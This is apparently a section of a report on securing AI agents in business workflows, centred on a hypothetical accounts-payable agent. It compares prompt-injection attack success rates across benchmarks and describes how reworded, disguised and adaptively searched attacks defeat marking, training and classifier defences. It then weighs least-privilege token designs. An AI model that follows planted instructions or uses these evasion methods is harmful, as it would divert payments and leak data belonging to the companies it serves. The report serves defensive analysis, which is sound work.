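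An approved tool list helps only if somebody checks what goes on it. The malicious n8n add-ons looked like legitimate integrations, so the list should name the exact publisher and version as well as the product. For agent tools, a reviewer could ask what information the task requires. The invented company could have ordinary software pass only an amount and two currency codes to its converter, regardless of what the tool's description specifies. This would stop the agent from sending the converter a contract, but a tool that legitimately summarises contracts would still receive them.

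Customers reviewing a vendor like Salesloft could ask where it stores their tokens, who can decrypt them and how quickly it can revoke them all. No published account of the Drift theft shows that these questions would have uncovered the weakness, but they might at least have led customers to grant fewer permissions or to keep passwords out of the connected records.

If the invented company ran the workflow platform on its own servers, its tokens would not be stored with a vendor that also holds its other customers' tokens. The company would then have to install fixes itself, which the owners of most of the n8n servers Censys could check had not done. ServiceNow installs fixes for the customers whose systems it hosts, but those customers had to wait for it during the 44 days before the June fix.

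## How often do injected instructions succeed against current models and filters?

A thief with a stolen token can bypass the model, but a prompt injection works only if the model follows the planted text. Researchers measure the attack success rate, which is the share of test attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. The rates published for leading models in 2026 range from under 1% to over 50%, and much of that spread comes from differences between the tests.

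### FrontierBreach: attacks hidden in office work

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, published in November 2026, tests agents on long professional tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. The tasks come from GDPval, OpenAI's collection of work assignments from many occupations. PromptArmor's software added malicious material to each task, using methods generalised from attacks its researchers had found. The attackers' goals include stealing data, installing ransomware and making unauthorised changes to a system.

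PromptArmor says it checks results with "deterministic verification". In software testing, that normally means a program looks for a specific event, such as data arriving at a certain address, and always gives the same verdict on the same evidence. The usual alternative is to ask another LLM whether the attack worked, and that LLM can be wrong.

| Model | Developer | Attack success rate | Margin of error (percentage points) |
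|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 2.4% | ±2.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4.3% | ±2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Muse Wonder | Meta | 15.2% | ±5.1 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Google | 22.4% | ±5.9 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Alibaba | 30.5% | ±6.5 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 31.4% | ±6.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
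| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | DeepSeek | 51.4% | ±7.1 |
| Beam 1.0 | Reflection | 72.9% | ±6.3 |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

Another eight models scored between 30.0% and 50.0%. The average for the 21 models PromptArmor originally tested was 34.9%, which matches the published rates if Gemini 4 Carbon was added later. The margins are 95% confidence intervals. Those of the two Gemini 4 models overlap heavily, so their order could easily be due to chance, but the gap between Claude Fable 5.2 and Grok 4.5 is too large for that.

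A newer version isn't always safer. xAI's rate fell from 91.4% with Grok 4.5 to 33.3% with Grok 4.7, but Moonshot's rose from 31.4% with Kimi K3 to 50.0% with Kimi K3.1 Pro. A company's risk may therefore change greatly when its vendor replaces the model behind its agent.

The leaderboard also has the note "k=5" but does not define k. In prompt-injection research, k often means the number of attempts the attacker gets, but here it could mean that PromptArmor ran every test five times and averaged the results. The published rates fit this second reading slightly better, because each of the 22 equals a whole number of successes out of 210, which could be 42 scenarios with five runs each. However, 210 scenarios with five attempts at each would produce the same percentages.

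If k is the number of attempts, Claude Fable 5.2's 10.0% is the chance of at least one success in five, and a single attempt would succeed only about 2% of the time if attempts were independent. If k is the number of runs, 10.0% is the rate for one attempt, but the margins of error are probably too narrow, because they are close to what 210 independent trials would give, and five runs of one scenario will often end the same way. If they always did, PromptArmor would effectively have 42 results per model, and the margin at 10% would be about ±9 points instead of ±4.

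PromptArmor sells AI security services, so it benefits when companies worry about these attacks. It also advertises the benchmark's attacks as having the leading success rates against models from every provider. Attacks chosen because they work are useful for finding weaknesses, but they will overstate how often an average attacker succeeds. PromptArmor ran all the models at medium effort, which limits how much reasoning they do, and the results might differ at other settings.

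### The same models in other tests

AI developers publish the results of their own pre-release tests in reports called system cards. In *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier quotes much lower rates from Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5. On an indirect-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15. The rates for the previous model, Opus 4.8, were 0.5% and 5.5%. Within 15 attempts, the rate was 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

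The attack success rate against Opus 5 is 0.2%, 2.0% or 10.0%, depending on the test and the number of attempts. Anthropic has an interest in a low figure and PromptArmor in a high one, but they used different attacks on different tasks, which could explain the gap even if neither did anything improper.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Anthropic's browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. Even if this result is accurate, the true success rate of attacks in similar scenarios could be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, calls the model the company's most robust yet on the external benchmark.

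OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). The model therefore failed nearly 300 times as often against indirect attacks, which reach an agent through invoices and emails.

Tests of business agents disagree just as much. Taktile (2026) tested 16 models in an underwriting workflow, where an agent assesses applications for credit or insurance. OpenAI's models resisted 99.6% of the attacks on average, and the small GPT-5 Mini resisted all of them. Google's models averaged 85.3%. Google's newer models came first in FrontierBreach, so a buyer choosing between the two companies from Taktile's results in June might have chosen differently in November. *ENT-IPI Bench* (Cohen and Simon Segal, 2026), a study for the AI security company Alice, tested eight models on 147 scenarios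 from seven industries, and every model failed in more than half.

*The Framing Gap* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) shows how much the wording of an attack can affect the result. The researchers gave an agent a fake secret, told it not to send the secret anywhere except one trusted server, and asked it to summarise a web page. The agent's tools only recorded what it tried to do. An attack counted as successful if the agent kept the secret when it read a clean page but leaked it when it read the attacker's version.

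Rahman and Kim first tried ten openly worded kinds of attack on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and none succeeded in 200 trials. They then wrote eight versions that disguised a request for the same leak as part of the task. These succeeded in 40% of trials overall, with individual versions ranging from 0% to 100%. The pattern held for five of the six models they tested, but all six were old or small, so the percentages are weak evidence about Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra. Attacks on the same model can succeed 0% of the time with one set of wordings and 40% with another, which is a problem for any benchmark that uses a fixed set.

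Writing a successful attack from scratch was much harder than rewording one that already worked. Rahman and Kim wrote 13 new pages, and none worked in 130 trials. They calculated that an attacker who tried three of five rewordings of one successful page, chosen at random, would have about a 96% chance of success. Five is a small sample, but the contrast suggests that one published or shared attack could greatly help people who couldn't have invented it.

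### Why a low rate may not be enough

An attacker who fails can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 is

1 − (1 − p)²⁰.

At Gemini 4 Carbon's 2.4% rate in FrontierBreach, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is about 38%. At Claude Fable 5.2's 10.0%, it is about 88%. These figures assume that PromptArmor's rates are per attempt. If k=5 means that each rate already covers five attempts, 20 attempts make only four sets, and the chances fall to about 9% and 34%.

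An attacker could easily make twenty attempts against the invented company from the earlier sections. It receives about 95 invoices each working day, so one extra PDF a day for a month would hardly stand out. The attacker could also send one email to each of 1,000 companies. At a 2.4% success rate, about 24 of the emails would succeed.

Real attempts aren't independent, however, and the formula can be wrong in either direction. It overstates the risk when some agents are much easier to deceive than others. Suppose 10 of 100 companies have agents that always follow a certain attack, and the other 90 have agents that never do. The average success rate is 10%, but sending the attack 20 times to each company still succeeds at only those 10, whereas the formula gives 88%.

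The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on an older model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would be about 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100. Assuming independence therefore gives a fair estimate for the first few attempts but then overestimates the success rate, presumably because almost no attacks worked in some test scenarios.

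The formula understates the risk when the attacker learns from each failure, because it gives every attempt the same chance of success. A person who sees an agent ignore one approach will try another. Gray Swan's *Your AI agent can be compromised* describes a three-week contest in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 models. They succeeded 8,648 times, and successes kept coming at a steady rate.

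The choice of which attacks to count affects the success rate even more. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports a contest with 1.8 million attacks and over 60,000 successes, an overall rate of about 3%. The organisers then built a benchmark from the contest data, and its attacks succeeded nearly 100% of the time against every agent they tested. The 3% includes all the failed drafts, which a criminal who buys or copies a finished attack doesn't have to repeat.

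Success rates also depend on how the agent acts. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, another older model, attackers never succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, they succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. Additional safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. Many business automations, including Microsoft's Payables Agent, work through screens, so coding results could badly understate their risk.

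Benchmark rates therefore don't apply directly to a company's workflow. The hypothetical accounts-payable agent has different tools and instructions from any agent in these tests, and its vendor may have added filters around the model. Rahman and Kim found that attacks which caused leaks from GPT-4o up to 100% of the time failed in all 48 valid trials on the ChatGPT product. They couldn't tell why, and with only 48 trials, the true success rate could still be as high as 7.4%.

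Studies also define success differently. In Gray Swan's contest, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user. An automated invoice process may have nobody watching it, so an attack that the contest scored as a failure could still divert a payment. A company gets a better estimate by testing its own agent, with the permissions it normally has, in a copy of the workflow where no money moves. It would have to repeat the test whenever the vendor changed the model.

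### Training, marking and filtering

Most defences against injection try to make the model ignore planted text or to stop the text from reaching it. None of them gives the model a firm boundary between instructions and data, so they lower the success rate but don't guarantee that it stays below any particular level.

One defense is to train the model to rank instructions by source. OpenAI's published ranking puts the company's own rules first, then the application developer's, then the user's requests. Tool output, including web pages and retrieved documents, has no authority by default. Researchers generate example documents containing planted instructions and train the model to continue its original task when it reads them. For accounts payable, an example might pair an invoice that asks for a change of bank account with a response that extracts only the amount and the order number.

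This training can reduce successful attacks without a separate filter or extra steps for the user. But the model learns from the attacks its developers thought to include. Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* on research in which training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may contain the same attack many times. Ranking also fails if the surrounding software mislabels the text's source. He, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Context Gets Root* that all six coding-agent programs they tested could present text from an outside file as a user's request.

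A second method is to mark outside text as data. A developer might put special characters around a supplier's email and tell the model not to follow any instructions between them. In a variant called prompt sandwiching, the software repeats the user's task after the outside text so the model is less likely to lose track of it. Developers can easily add marking to any model without retraining it. Taktile found that its tagging software gave substantial extra protection in the underwriting workflow, but marking alone made no difference in the eBay experiment described earlier. The experiments used different models and attacks, and Taktile was testing its own product, so the results don't show how much marking would help another company.

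The third method is a classifier, a separate model that estimates how likely incoming text is to contain an attack. Software blocks any text that scores above a chosen threshold. Other classifiers check the main model's output before the software acts on it. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more genuine documents. If a filter wrongly flagged 1% of the invented company's 2,000 monthly invoices, a clerk would have to check 20 of them, which is manageable. At 10%, the clerk would have to check 200, and the company would lose much of the benefit of automation.

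### Attacks designed for the defence

Developers often test these methods on a fixed list of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that this is the wrong test, because a real attacker can study a defence and then change the attack. The group, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Ten of the 12 address prompt injection, and the other two mainly address jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model break its developer's rules.

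Their software repeatedly generated several candidate attacks, tried them on the defended model, scored the results, and used the best candidates to write the next set. In one version, an LLM suggested changes to the successful candidates. In another, the researchers retrained the attacking LLM after each round to make it more likely to write high-scoring attacks. They also ran a contest in which more than 500 people tried to defeat the defences by hand.

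| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Uses special markers to separate trusted text from the rest | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's task after outside text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of injection | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Classifiers that look for attacks | Above 90% for each |
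| PIGuard | Another classifier | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its tool requests | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

On a fixed set of attacks, the success rate was as low as 1% against the two marking methods and 2% against MetaSecAlign. Changing the attacks raised it to more than 95%. On a selected group of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human contestants collectively succeeded in all of them.

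These attackers had advantages that a stranger emailing invoices may lack. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave them a lot of computing power, and in the tests of classifiers, the attacking software received the classifier's confidence score after each attempt. Someone attacking the invented company would see only whether a reply arrived or a payment went through. But an attacker can download some of these classifiers, practise on them privately, and send the company only the finished attack. Model Armor is proprietary, which makes it harder to practise against, but it still failed more than 90% of the time.

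Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks still succeeded when they combined several filters. Many successful attacks looked like routine business text, and a classifier could not have flagged them without also flagging more documents that were harmless. This is a problem for accounts payable, where a genuine supplier may also ask to update a bank account.

Rahman and Kim found a similar weakness in SecAlign, which trains a model to ignore instructions in outside text. In a standard attack, a small model without this training followed the injected instructions in all 20 trials, and the same model with it followed them in none. The protection didn't carry over to their reworded attacks, a different kind of attack, where the SecAlign model leaked the secret 32.5% of the time and the model without the training leaked it 21.2% of the time. Repeated runs varied by about 13 points, so this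 difference doesn't show that the training made matters worse.

In one test by Rahman and Kim, stricter instructions stopped GPT-4o from leaking a secret, but a small edit to them made it leak more often than before. The leak rate fell from 31.9% to zero when the instructions listed prohibited ways of sending the secret and forbade sending it "in any form". When Rahman and Kim removed those three words and kept the list, the rate rose to 48.8%.

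The researchers' own detector caught all 80 reworded attacks and flagged no clean pages. However, they had told it exactly what kind of attack to look for and did not try to design attacks to evade it. They describe its perfect score as an upper bound. The defences that kept the attack success rate at or close to zero did not depend on recognising the attack, because they restricted where the agent could send data or kept the secret away from the part of the system that read the page.

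A targeted attack can also succeed against a vendor's live product after tests it commissioned found no successful attacks. Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, recounts that an outside firm hired by Anthropic ran 72 scenarios ten times each against an automatic safety check in Anthropic's coding tool and had a 0.00% success rate, but that the researcher Johann Rehberger later reached roughly 60% to 80% in a small sample.

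### What criminals have done with it

These success rates come from companies, researchers and contestants who had permission to attack the systems or attacked copies of them. They show that injection can work, but not how often criminals use it. Reports often confuse the two. VentureBeat, for example, introduces PromptArmor's method of stealing files from Claude Cowork as a real-world attack that validates the threat, but PromptArmor's researchers carried it out, not criminals.

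EchoLeak, ForcedLeak, SearchLeak and AppOmni's ServiceNow test were also researchers' demonstrations, and none is known to have led to a real theft.

None of the four criminal cases from 2026 is a confirmed theft by prompt injection. The Vercel attackers used a stolen token, the n8n attackers used malicious add-ons, and the Langflow attackers exploited a software flaw. The published accounts of the Binance theft don't establish whether anyone deceived its AI tool with planted text.

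Cross reports that IBM puts the average cost of a breach from prompt injection at $5.89 million. If this second-hand figure is accurate, companies have attributed some real losses to prompt injection, but an average doesn't show how many breaches there were or who caused them.

Some criminal use may also go unrecognised. The agent's log can look normal after an attack, so a company may record the loss as ordinary invoice fraud, especially if nobody keeps the original PDF or checks it for hidden text. There is enough public evidence to treat injection as a serious weakness that criminals could exploit, but not enough to estimate how often they do. For now, the victims of attacks using stolen credentials and unpatched software are much better documented.

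### Is 99% protection a failure?

Willison considers even a 95% catch rate a failing grade in security, because an attacker can keep looking for an attack that gets through. In August 2025, Schneier wrote, in a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks." Results have improved since then, as Schneier acknowledges in his post on Opus 5, but some attacks succeeded against even the best models in FrontierBreach. The Decoder notes that OpenAI has conceded that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

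The other view is that a defence can be worth having if it makes attacks more expensive. Nasr and colleagues defeated every classifier they tested, but still call such filters useful because they block unsophisticated attackers. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each of four models. The estimates differ more than a hundredfold between models, and FAR.AI found no general method costing less than an estimated $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Those figures don't apply to prompt injection, but a company would learn more from a similar estimate for it than from a percentage score on a fixed list of attacks.

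A filter can also help by raising an alarm. Suppose each attempt on the invented company succeeds 2.4% of the time, and each failure has a 10% chance of alerting someone who then blocks the attacker for good. The attacker's chance of ever succeeding is

0.024 / (1 − 0.976 × 0.9) ≈ 20%,

however many emails they are prepared to send. Without the alerts, and with the same chance each time, they would eventually succeed. The 10% is invented, and an attacker who can open new email accounts is hard to block for good, but a failed attack is far more useful to the company if somebody finds out about it.

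Whether the extra cost deters attackers depends on what a success is worth. Suppose a diverted payment brings the attacker $50,000. At the 0.2% success rate given for Opus 5 in the system card, one email in 500 succeeds, so each email is worth $100 on average and costs almost nothing to send. A filter that stopped nine in ten of the attacks that would otherwise succeed would reduce that value to $10. This might discourage someone who had to write a new attack for every company, but not someone reusing a finished one. If the agent had no permission to change bank details, this attack would be worth nothing even if the model followed the planted text every time.

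## How can least privilege be applied to an agent that chooses its own steps?

Least privilege can prevent an attacker from gaining anything even when the model is deceived, but it requires knowing the task and its steps in advance, and an agent chooses its steps as it runs. In the draft NIST paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask the public how to establish least privilege when an agent's actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed".

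A company can avoid part of this problem by setting permissions when each task begins, so that nobody has to predict everything the agent will do. When an invoice arrives, for example, ordinary software can work out what access that invoice should require, grant only that, and check each step the agent then takes.

### Identities, permissions and tokens

Each agent first needs its own identity. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise developers to give every agent its own cryptographic keys or certificates, keep a registry of approved agents, and refuse access to any agent or key that isn't in it. According to NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future*, however, people commonly share their own credentials with agents, which makes it hard to establish who did what.

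Booth and colleagues list existing standards that can help, such as SPIFFE, which issues cryptographic identities to running software, and SCIM, which automates the creation and removal of accounts across systems. Automatic removal might have prevented the failure at the US General Services Administration, where employees kept access to bots that the agency had retired. A separate identity doesn't reduce an agent's access, but it lets a company restrict one agent without disrupting others that would otherwise share its account.

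The next step is to limit what that identity can do. A survey, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), applies least privilege at five levels:

- which tools the agent can see
- whether the current step requires the chosen tool
- which arguments the agent may give the tool, such as a recipient or an amount
- how much of the result goes back to the model
- how much authority the agent may pass to another agent

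In accounts payable, the arguments an agent passes to a tool matter most, because the same payment tool can pay a genuine bill or send a large sum to a thief. Traditional OAuth scopes are often too coarse to distinguish the two. NIST points to an extension called Rich Authorization Requests, which lets software request much narrower permissions, such as permission to make one payment of a stated amount.

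A task-limited token enforces these restrictions. When an invoice reaches the invented company, ordinary software could identify the supplier and the open order, then request a token that covers only that supplier's record and one payment up to the order's value. The token would expire when the task ended, or after ten minutes if the agent got stuck. The model could not set or change the token's permissions, because if the agent could get another permission by asking, anyone who deceived it with text could get that permission too.

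Short lifetimes help mainly against theft. If an intruder copied such tokens from a vendor's server, most would already have expired. A standard called DPoP ties a token to a private key, so a thief needs the key as well. In September, NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. Neither short lifetimes nor DPoP does much against prompt injection, because the deceived agent holds a valid token and the right key, and ten minutes is plenty of time to change a bank account.

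### Checking each request and recording its origin

A permission that was correct when the agent started may be wrong later in the task, so the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend checking every request at a central decision point. Before a tool runs, a separate program receives the agent's identity, the action, the record and the arguments, then allows or denies the request. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) builds a similar division into the software that runs the agent, so that the model proposes actions and the host program authorises them.

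These checks can be fast. In tests reported in *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026), a service typically responded in about 2 milliseconds when it checked a task-limited token itself, and in 14 to 24 milliseconds when it consulted an external policy program. The tests ran on a local machine, so a real network would add some delay, but an LLM often takes seconds to choose a step.

Anyone investigating a payment also needs to know where the authority for it came from. The agencies advise organisations to forbid unapproved delegation between agents unless it has an expiry time and a recorded chain of grants. At the invented company, this record could show that a purchasing manager placed an order, the invoice software issued a token for it, and the accounts-payable agent used the token to schedule a payment. If that agent asked another for help, the record would include the permissions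 it passed on.

Authority should stay the same or shrink at each step:

A₀ ⊇ A₁ ⊇ A₂ ⊇ …

Here A₀ is the set of actions open to the person who started the task, and each later set contains the actions open to the next agent in the chain. Under this rule, the second agent in AppOmni's ServiceNow test could have taken only actions open to the ticket-reading agent that recruited it, so it probably couldn't have copied the confidential text into the attacker's ticket. NIST describes Transaction Tokens, a specification in development that is meant to pass this information from one agent to the next and reduce authority along the way.

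### Acting as the user or under the agent's own account

Whether an agent uses an employee's authority or its own affects both its access and the evidence it leaves.

| Arrangement | What the agent can reach | What the audit log shows |
|---|---|---|
| The employee's own login | Everything the employee can reach | The employee, even for steps they never saw |
| A token from the employee | The part of the employee's access that the scopes cover | The employee, plus the agent if the system records which application used the token |
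| The agent's own service account | The same systems and records, whoever makes the request | The agent, but not necessarily the person who made the request |
| The agent's own identity, with authority delegated for one task | Only what both the employee's permissions and the task allow | The agent, the employee and the task |

The last arrangement gives the narrowest access and the most useful log. Booth and colleagues propose linking agents to specific users so that someone remains accountable for what the agents do. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*, industry coalitions made a similar request to NIST, asking that people be able to authorise particular tasks without exposing their main credentials or granting unrestricted access.

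When an email triggers an agent, the agent has no user to act for. Its authority to pay an invoice could instead come from the employee who placed the order, and the log could record that employee's name.

Giving an agent the user's own permissions does especially little to prevent unwanted reading. If a finance manager asks the agent about one invoice, a read-only token may still give it access to every contract and payroll file the manager can open. EchoLeak, for example, required only material the employee was entitled to read. To limit such a leak, the token must cover only the records the task requires, however senior the user is.

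### Dropping to the privileges of the text's author

A stricter rule, which David C endorses, limits an LLM to the privileges of whoever wrote the text it is reading. An agent reading a stranger's email would then have no tool for changing bank accounts, even if the finance director had started the task.

David C also suggests estimating the damage from an injection by imagining that the attacker has direct access to every tool the agent can use. The estimate then doesn't require guessing how persuasive the planted text might be.

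A prompt often contains text from several parties. The safest reading of the rule gives the agent only the permissions that all of them share:

P = P₁ ∩ P₂ ∩ … ∩ Pₙ,

where each P is the set of actions open to one party. Suppose the prompt contains emails from two competing suppliers. Each may see its own contract prices but not the other's, so the agent may see neither set of prices. That prevents a leak, but it also prevents the agent from comparing the two contracts for an employee.

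It also isn't safe to restore the agent's permissions while the outside text remains in the prompt. Software should treat a summary of a supplier's email, or any notes the agent saves from it, as the supplier's text. To enforce this, the system has to track the origin of everything the model reads. Booth and colleagues list this tracking as an area their project might explore, but many business systems don't record where text came from.

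The accounts-payable agent could pay anyone only if the rule made an exception for payments that match an order placed by an employee. Apart from that exception, the agent would have roughly the access that the supplier should have to its own account with the company. Ordinary software would identify the supplier by checking the sender's address against the company's records, and would forward any message from an unknown address to a clerk.

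| Operation | Before: one service account | After: a token for one invoice | What a deceived agent could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read mailbox | Every message | The message that started the task | Reread the attacker's text |
| Read supplier records | All 800 suppliers | The matching supplier, without its account number | Retrieve that supplier's order details |
| Change bank details | All 800 suppliers | No permission | Nothing |
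| Schedule payment | Any payment | One payment for an open order, up to its value, to the account on file | Pay a false or early bill into the supplier's usual account |
| Send email | Any address | The address on the supplier's record | Send misleading answers or that supplier's own information |
| Search shared files | Every file | That supplier's folder | Retrieve that supplier's contract |

With these permissions, the injected invoice described earlier would fail even if the model followed its instructions. The accounting program would reject the request to change the bank details, and payment for the real supplier's next invoice would go to the right account. If the attacker had forged the sender's address, any reply would go to the real supplier. An attacker who had broken into that supplier's mailbox could still get the reply, but could no longer get the other 799 suppliers' contracts.

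The fall from 800 records to one somewhat overstates the improvement, because an attacker needs only one well-chosen supplier. Removing the permission to change bank details protects that supplier as well, but a clerk then has to handle the ten genuine changes the company receives each month. If each took 15 minutes, including the phone call, that would be two and a half hours of work.

### What tests of narrower permissions show

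Models have managed their own access badly in tests. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) ran 500 attacks against each of four models in two designs. On average, the attacks succeeded 90.55% of the time when the agent chose its steps one by one, and 79.05% when it first wrote a plan. Attacks on GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, both older models, succeeded more than 90% of the time in the step-by-step design. Planning helped in most cases, but an agent still needs access limits that the model can't override.

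Hagverdiyev measured what such a limit does after a model has been deceived. The experiment used five small models and 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, email and payments. Each model read text containing a planted instruction and then made a request. The software saved that request and submitted it several times under different permissions, restoring the files and other data before each attempt. Differences in the results therefore came from the permissions, not from changes in the model's request.

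The models made 2,054 requests that went outside their assigned tasks. With a broad token, the service carried out 1,649 of them, or 8.9% to 37.8% of valid decisions, depending on the model. With task-limited tokens, the service refused all such requests, although the models were deceived just as often.

That zero follows almost automatically from the design, because Hagverdiyev counted an action as harmful if it was outside the task's list of permitted actions and records, and the limited tokens enforced the same list. The result confirms that the enforcement worked and shows how much harm the broad token allowed. It doesn't show that a company could write an equally accurate list for its own tasks. The limited tokens also checked only the action and the record, so they couldn't have blocked a permitted payment with the wrong amount.

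Blocking a harmful request doesn't guarantee that the agent will finish its real work. After a refusal, the models continued safely in 54% to 100% of cases, but Hagverdiyev counted any permitted next step, or a decision to use no tool, as safe. A smaller test on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office tasks, did measure task completion. In 24 runs with planted instructions, successful attacks fell from 11 with the broad token to zero with the limited one, while completed tasks went from five to six. The agents completed too few tasks with either token to show much about how the restriction affects their real work.

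*AGENTCAP* (2026) provides better evidence of that drawback. Its software checks each tool request and rejects any that lacks a required earlier step, combines permissions that shouldn't go together, or contains a protected value that no trusted source supports. It returns the reason to the agent, which can try a permitted alternative. The tests used the AgentDojo and InjecAgent benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Model | Attack success without the check | Attack success with it | Fall in ordinary task completion (percentage points) |
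|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | 3.1 |
| AgentDojo | GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0.00% | 7.2 |
| InjecAgent | GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | 3.9 |
| InjecAgent | GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0.00% | 2.0 |

If the losses with GPT-5.4 carried over to the invented company, the agent would fail on 40 to 144 more of its 2,000 monthly invoices. This is a rough estimate because benchmark tasks differ from invoices, but a clerk could probably handle the extra failures. The loss also depends on how the rules are designed. Progent, another system that enforces permissions, completed 68.04% of ordinary tasks, compared with 78.35% for *AGENTCAP*.

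These checks apply to actions, so an attacker can't get past them just by rewording an email, which has worked against many filters. The attacker would have to find a harmful action that the rules permit or corrupt something the rules rely on.

*PRISM* (2026) tries to determine, before an agent starts, which permissions it needs. It removes tools in experiments and measures how the chance of completing a task changes, then groups similar tasks into roles with only the tools they require. This is more reliable than keeping whatever tools appear often in the logs, because an agent may often use a tool it doesn't need. The method cut permissions per role by 78.3% and limited the damage a hijacked agent could do to 15.9% of what full permissions allowed. Agents still completed 78.2% of tasks, and some of the failures would probably have happened with full permissions too.

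*PRISM* assigns a role before the agent begins, using only the task description. In an email-driven process, that description should come from the company's software. If it included the supplier's message, an attacker could make an ordinary invoice seem to need more powerful tools.

### When the attacker wants a permission the agent needs

Suppose the invented company finds phoning suppliers too slow and wants the agent to update bank details after all. It could issue a token that allows one change to one supplier's record and expires after a minute. But the agent would need the same permission to carry out a fraudulent request sent by an attacker who had broken into that supplier's mailbox. Least privilege can keep the fraud from spreading to other suppliers, but it provides no way to tell this request from a genuine one.

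The rule in *AGENTCAP* about protected values could stop the fraud by rejecting an account number that came only from an email. But it would also block genuine updates, because a supplier that had changed banks would send its new number by email too. Permission to update the number should therefore depend on separate evidence, such as the clerk's call to the phone number on file.

Payments raise a similar problem. The agent may need permission to pay an open order, and a dishonest supplier may send an invoice for goods it never delivered. The payment would match the order, the amount and the account on file. Requiring a delivery record from the warehouse would help, as long as the agent couldn't create or edit that record.

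### The work of keeping access narrow

Somebody has to decide what each kind of task requires. Hagverdiyev's scenarios came with hand-written lists of permitted actions and records. The invented company wouldn't need to write a separate list for every invoice, since software could fill in the supplier and amount. But it would need rules for credit notes, part payments and invoices with no order number, and would have to revise them when suppliers or internal systems changed.

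Software can generate some of these permissions from a written task. The survey *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes one such system, PAuth, but warns that a task's boundaries can be ambiguous and that a manipulated prompt may request too much access. An employee's instruction to "sort out this supplier's account" could mean answering a question or replacing the bank details. If the software read the supplier's email to work out which the employee meant, the supplier would help decide what the agent was allowed to do.

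Rules that block legitimate actions create pressure to widen access again. If the rules wrongly blocked 3% of the company's invoices, staff would face 60 stalled payments a month. An administrator could clear them all by restoring access to every supplier. NIST describes similar pressure on organisations to deploy agents quickly and show a return on their investment. Binance's co-CEO acknowledged that Binance had loosened some permissions during its AI push.

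When an agent lacks permission for an action it needs to process an invoice, it is safer to allow the action for that invoice only, with an expiry time, and change the general rule only if the same need keeps appearing. This takes more work than granting the permission permanently. Asking an employee to approve every exception isn't a complete solution. NIST warns that people who see too many requests start approving them automatically.

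Detailed official guidance is still in development. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that NIST's draft paper drew more than 600 formal responses. NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, has published a summary of the comments but was still inviting more on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI means super intelligence). The project had not yet produced its planned guide with worked examples.

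Buyers also lack an agreed way to compare products. The survey recommends measuring mistaken refusals, delays and the burden on users alongside the number of attacks prevented. A product that blocked every attack could still be a poor choice for accounts payable if it stopped so many genuine invoices that staff switched it off. The survey also recommends checking whether a product works with a company's existing access controls and preserves its audit records.

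## Can a workflow be designed so that a deceived model can do little harm?

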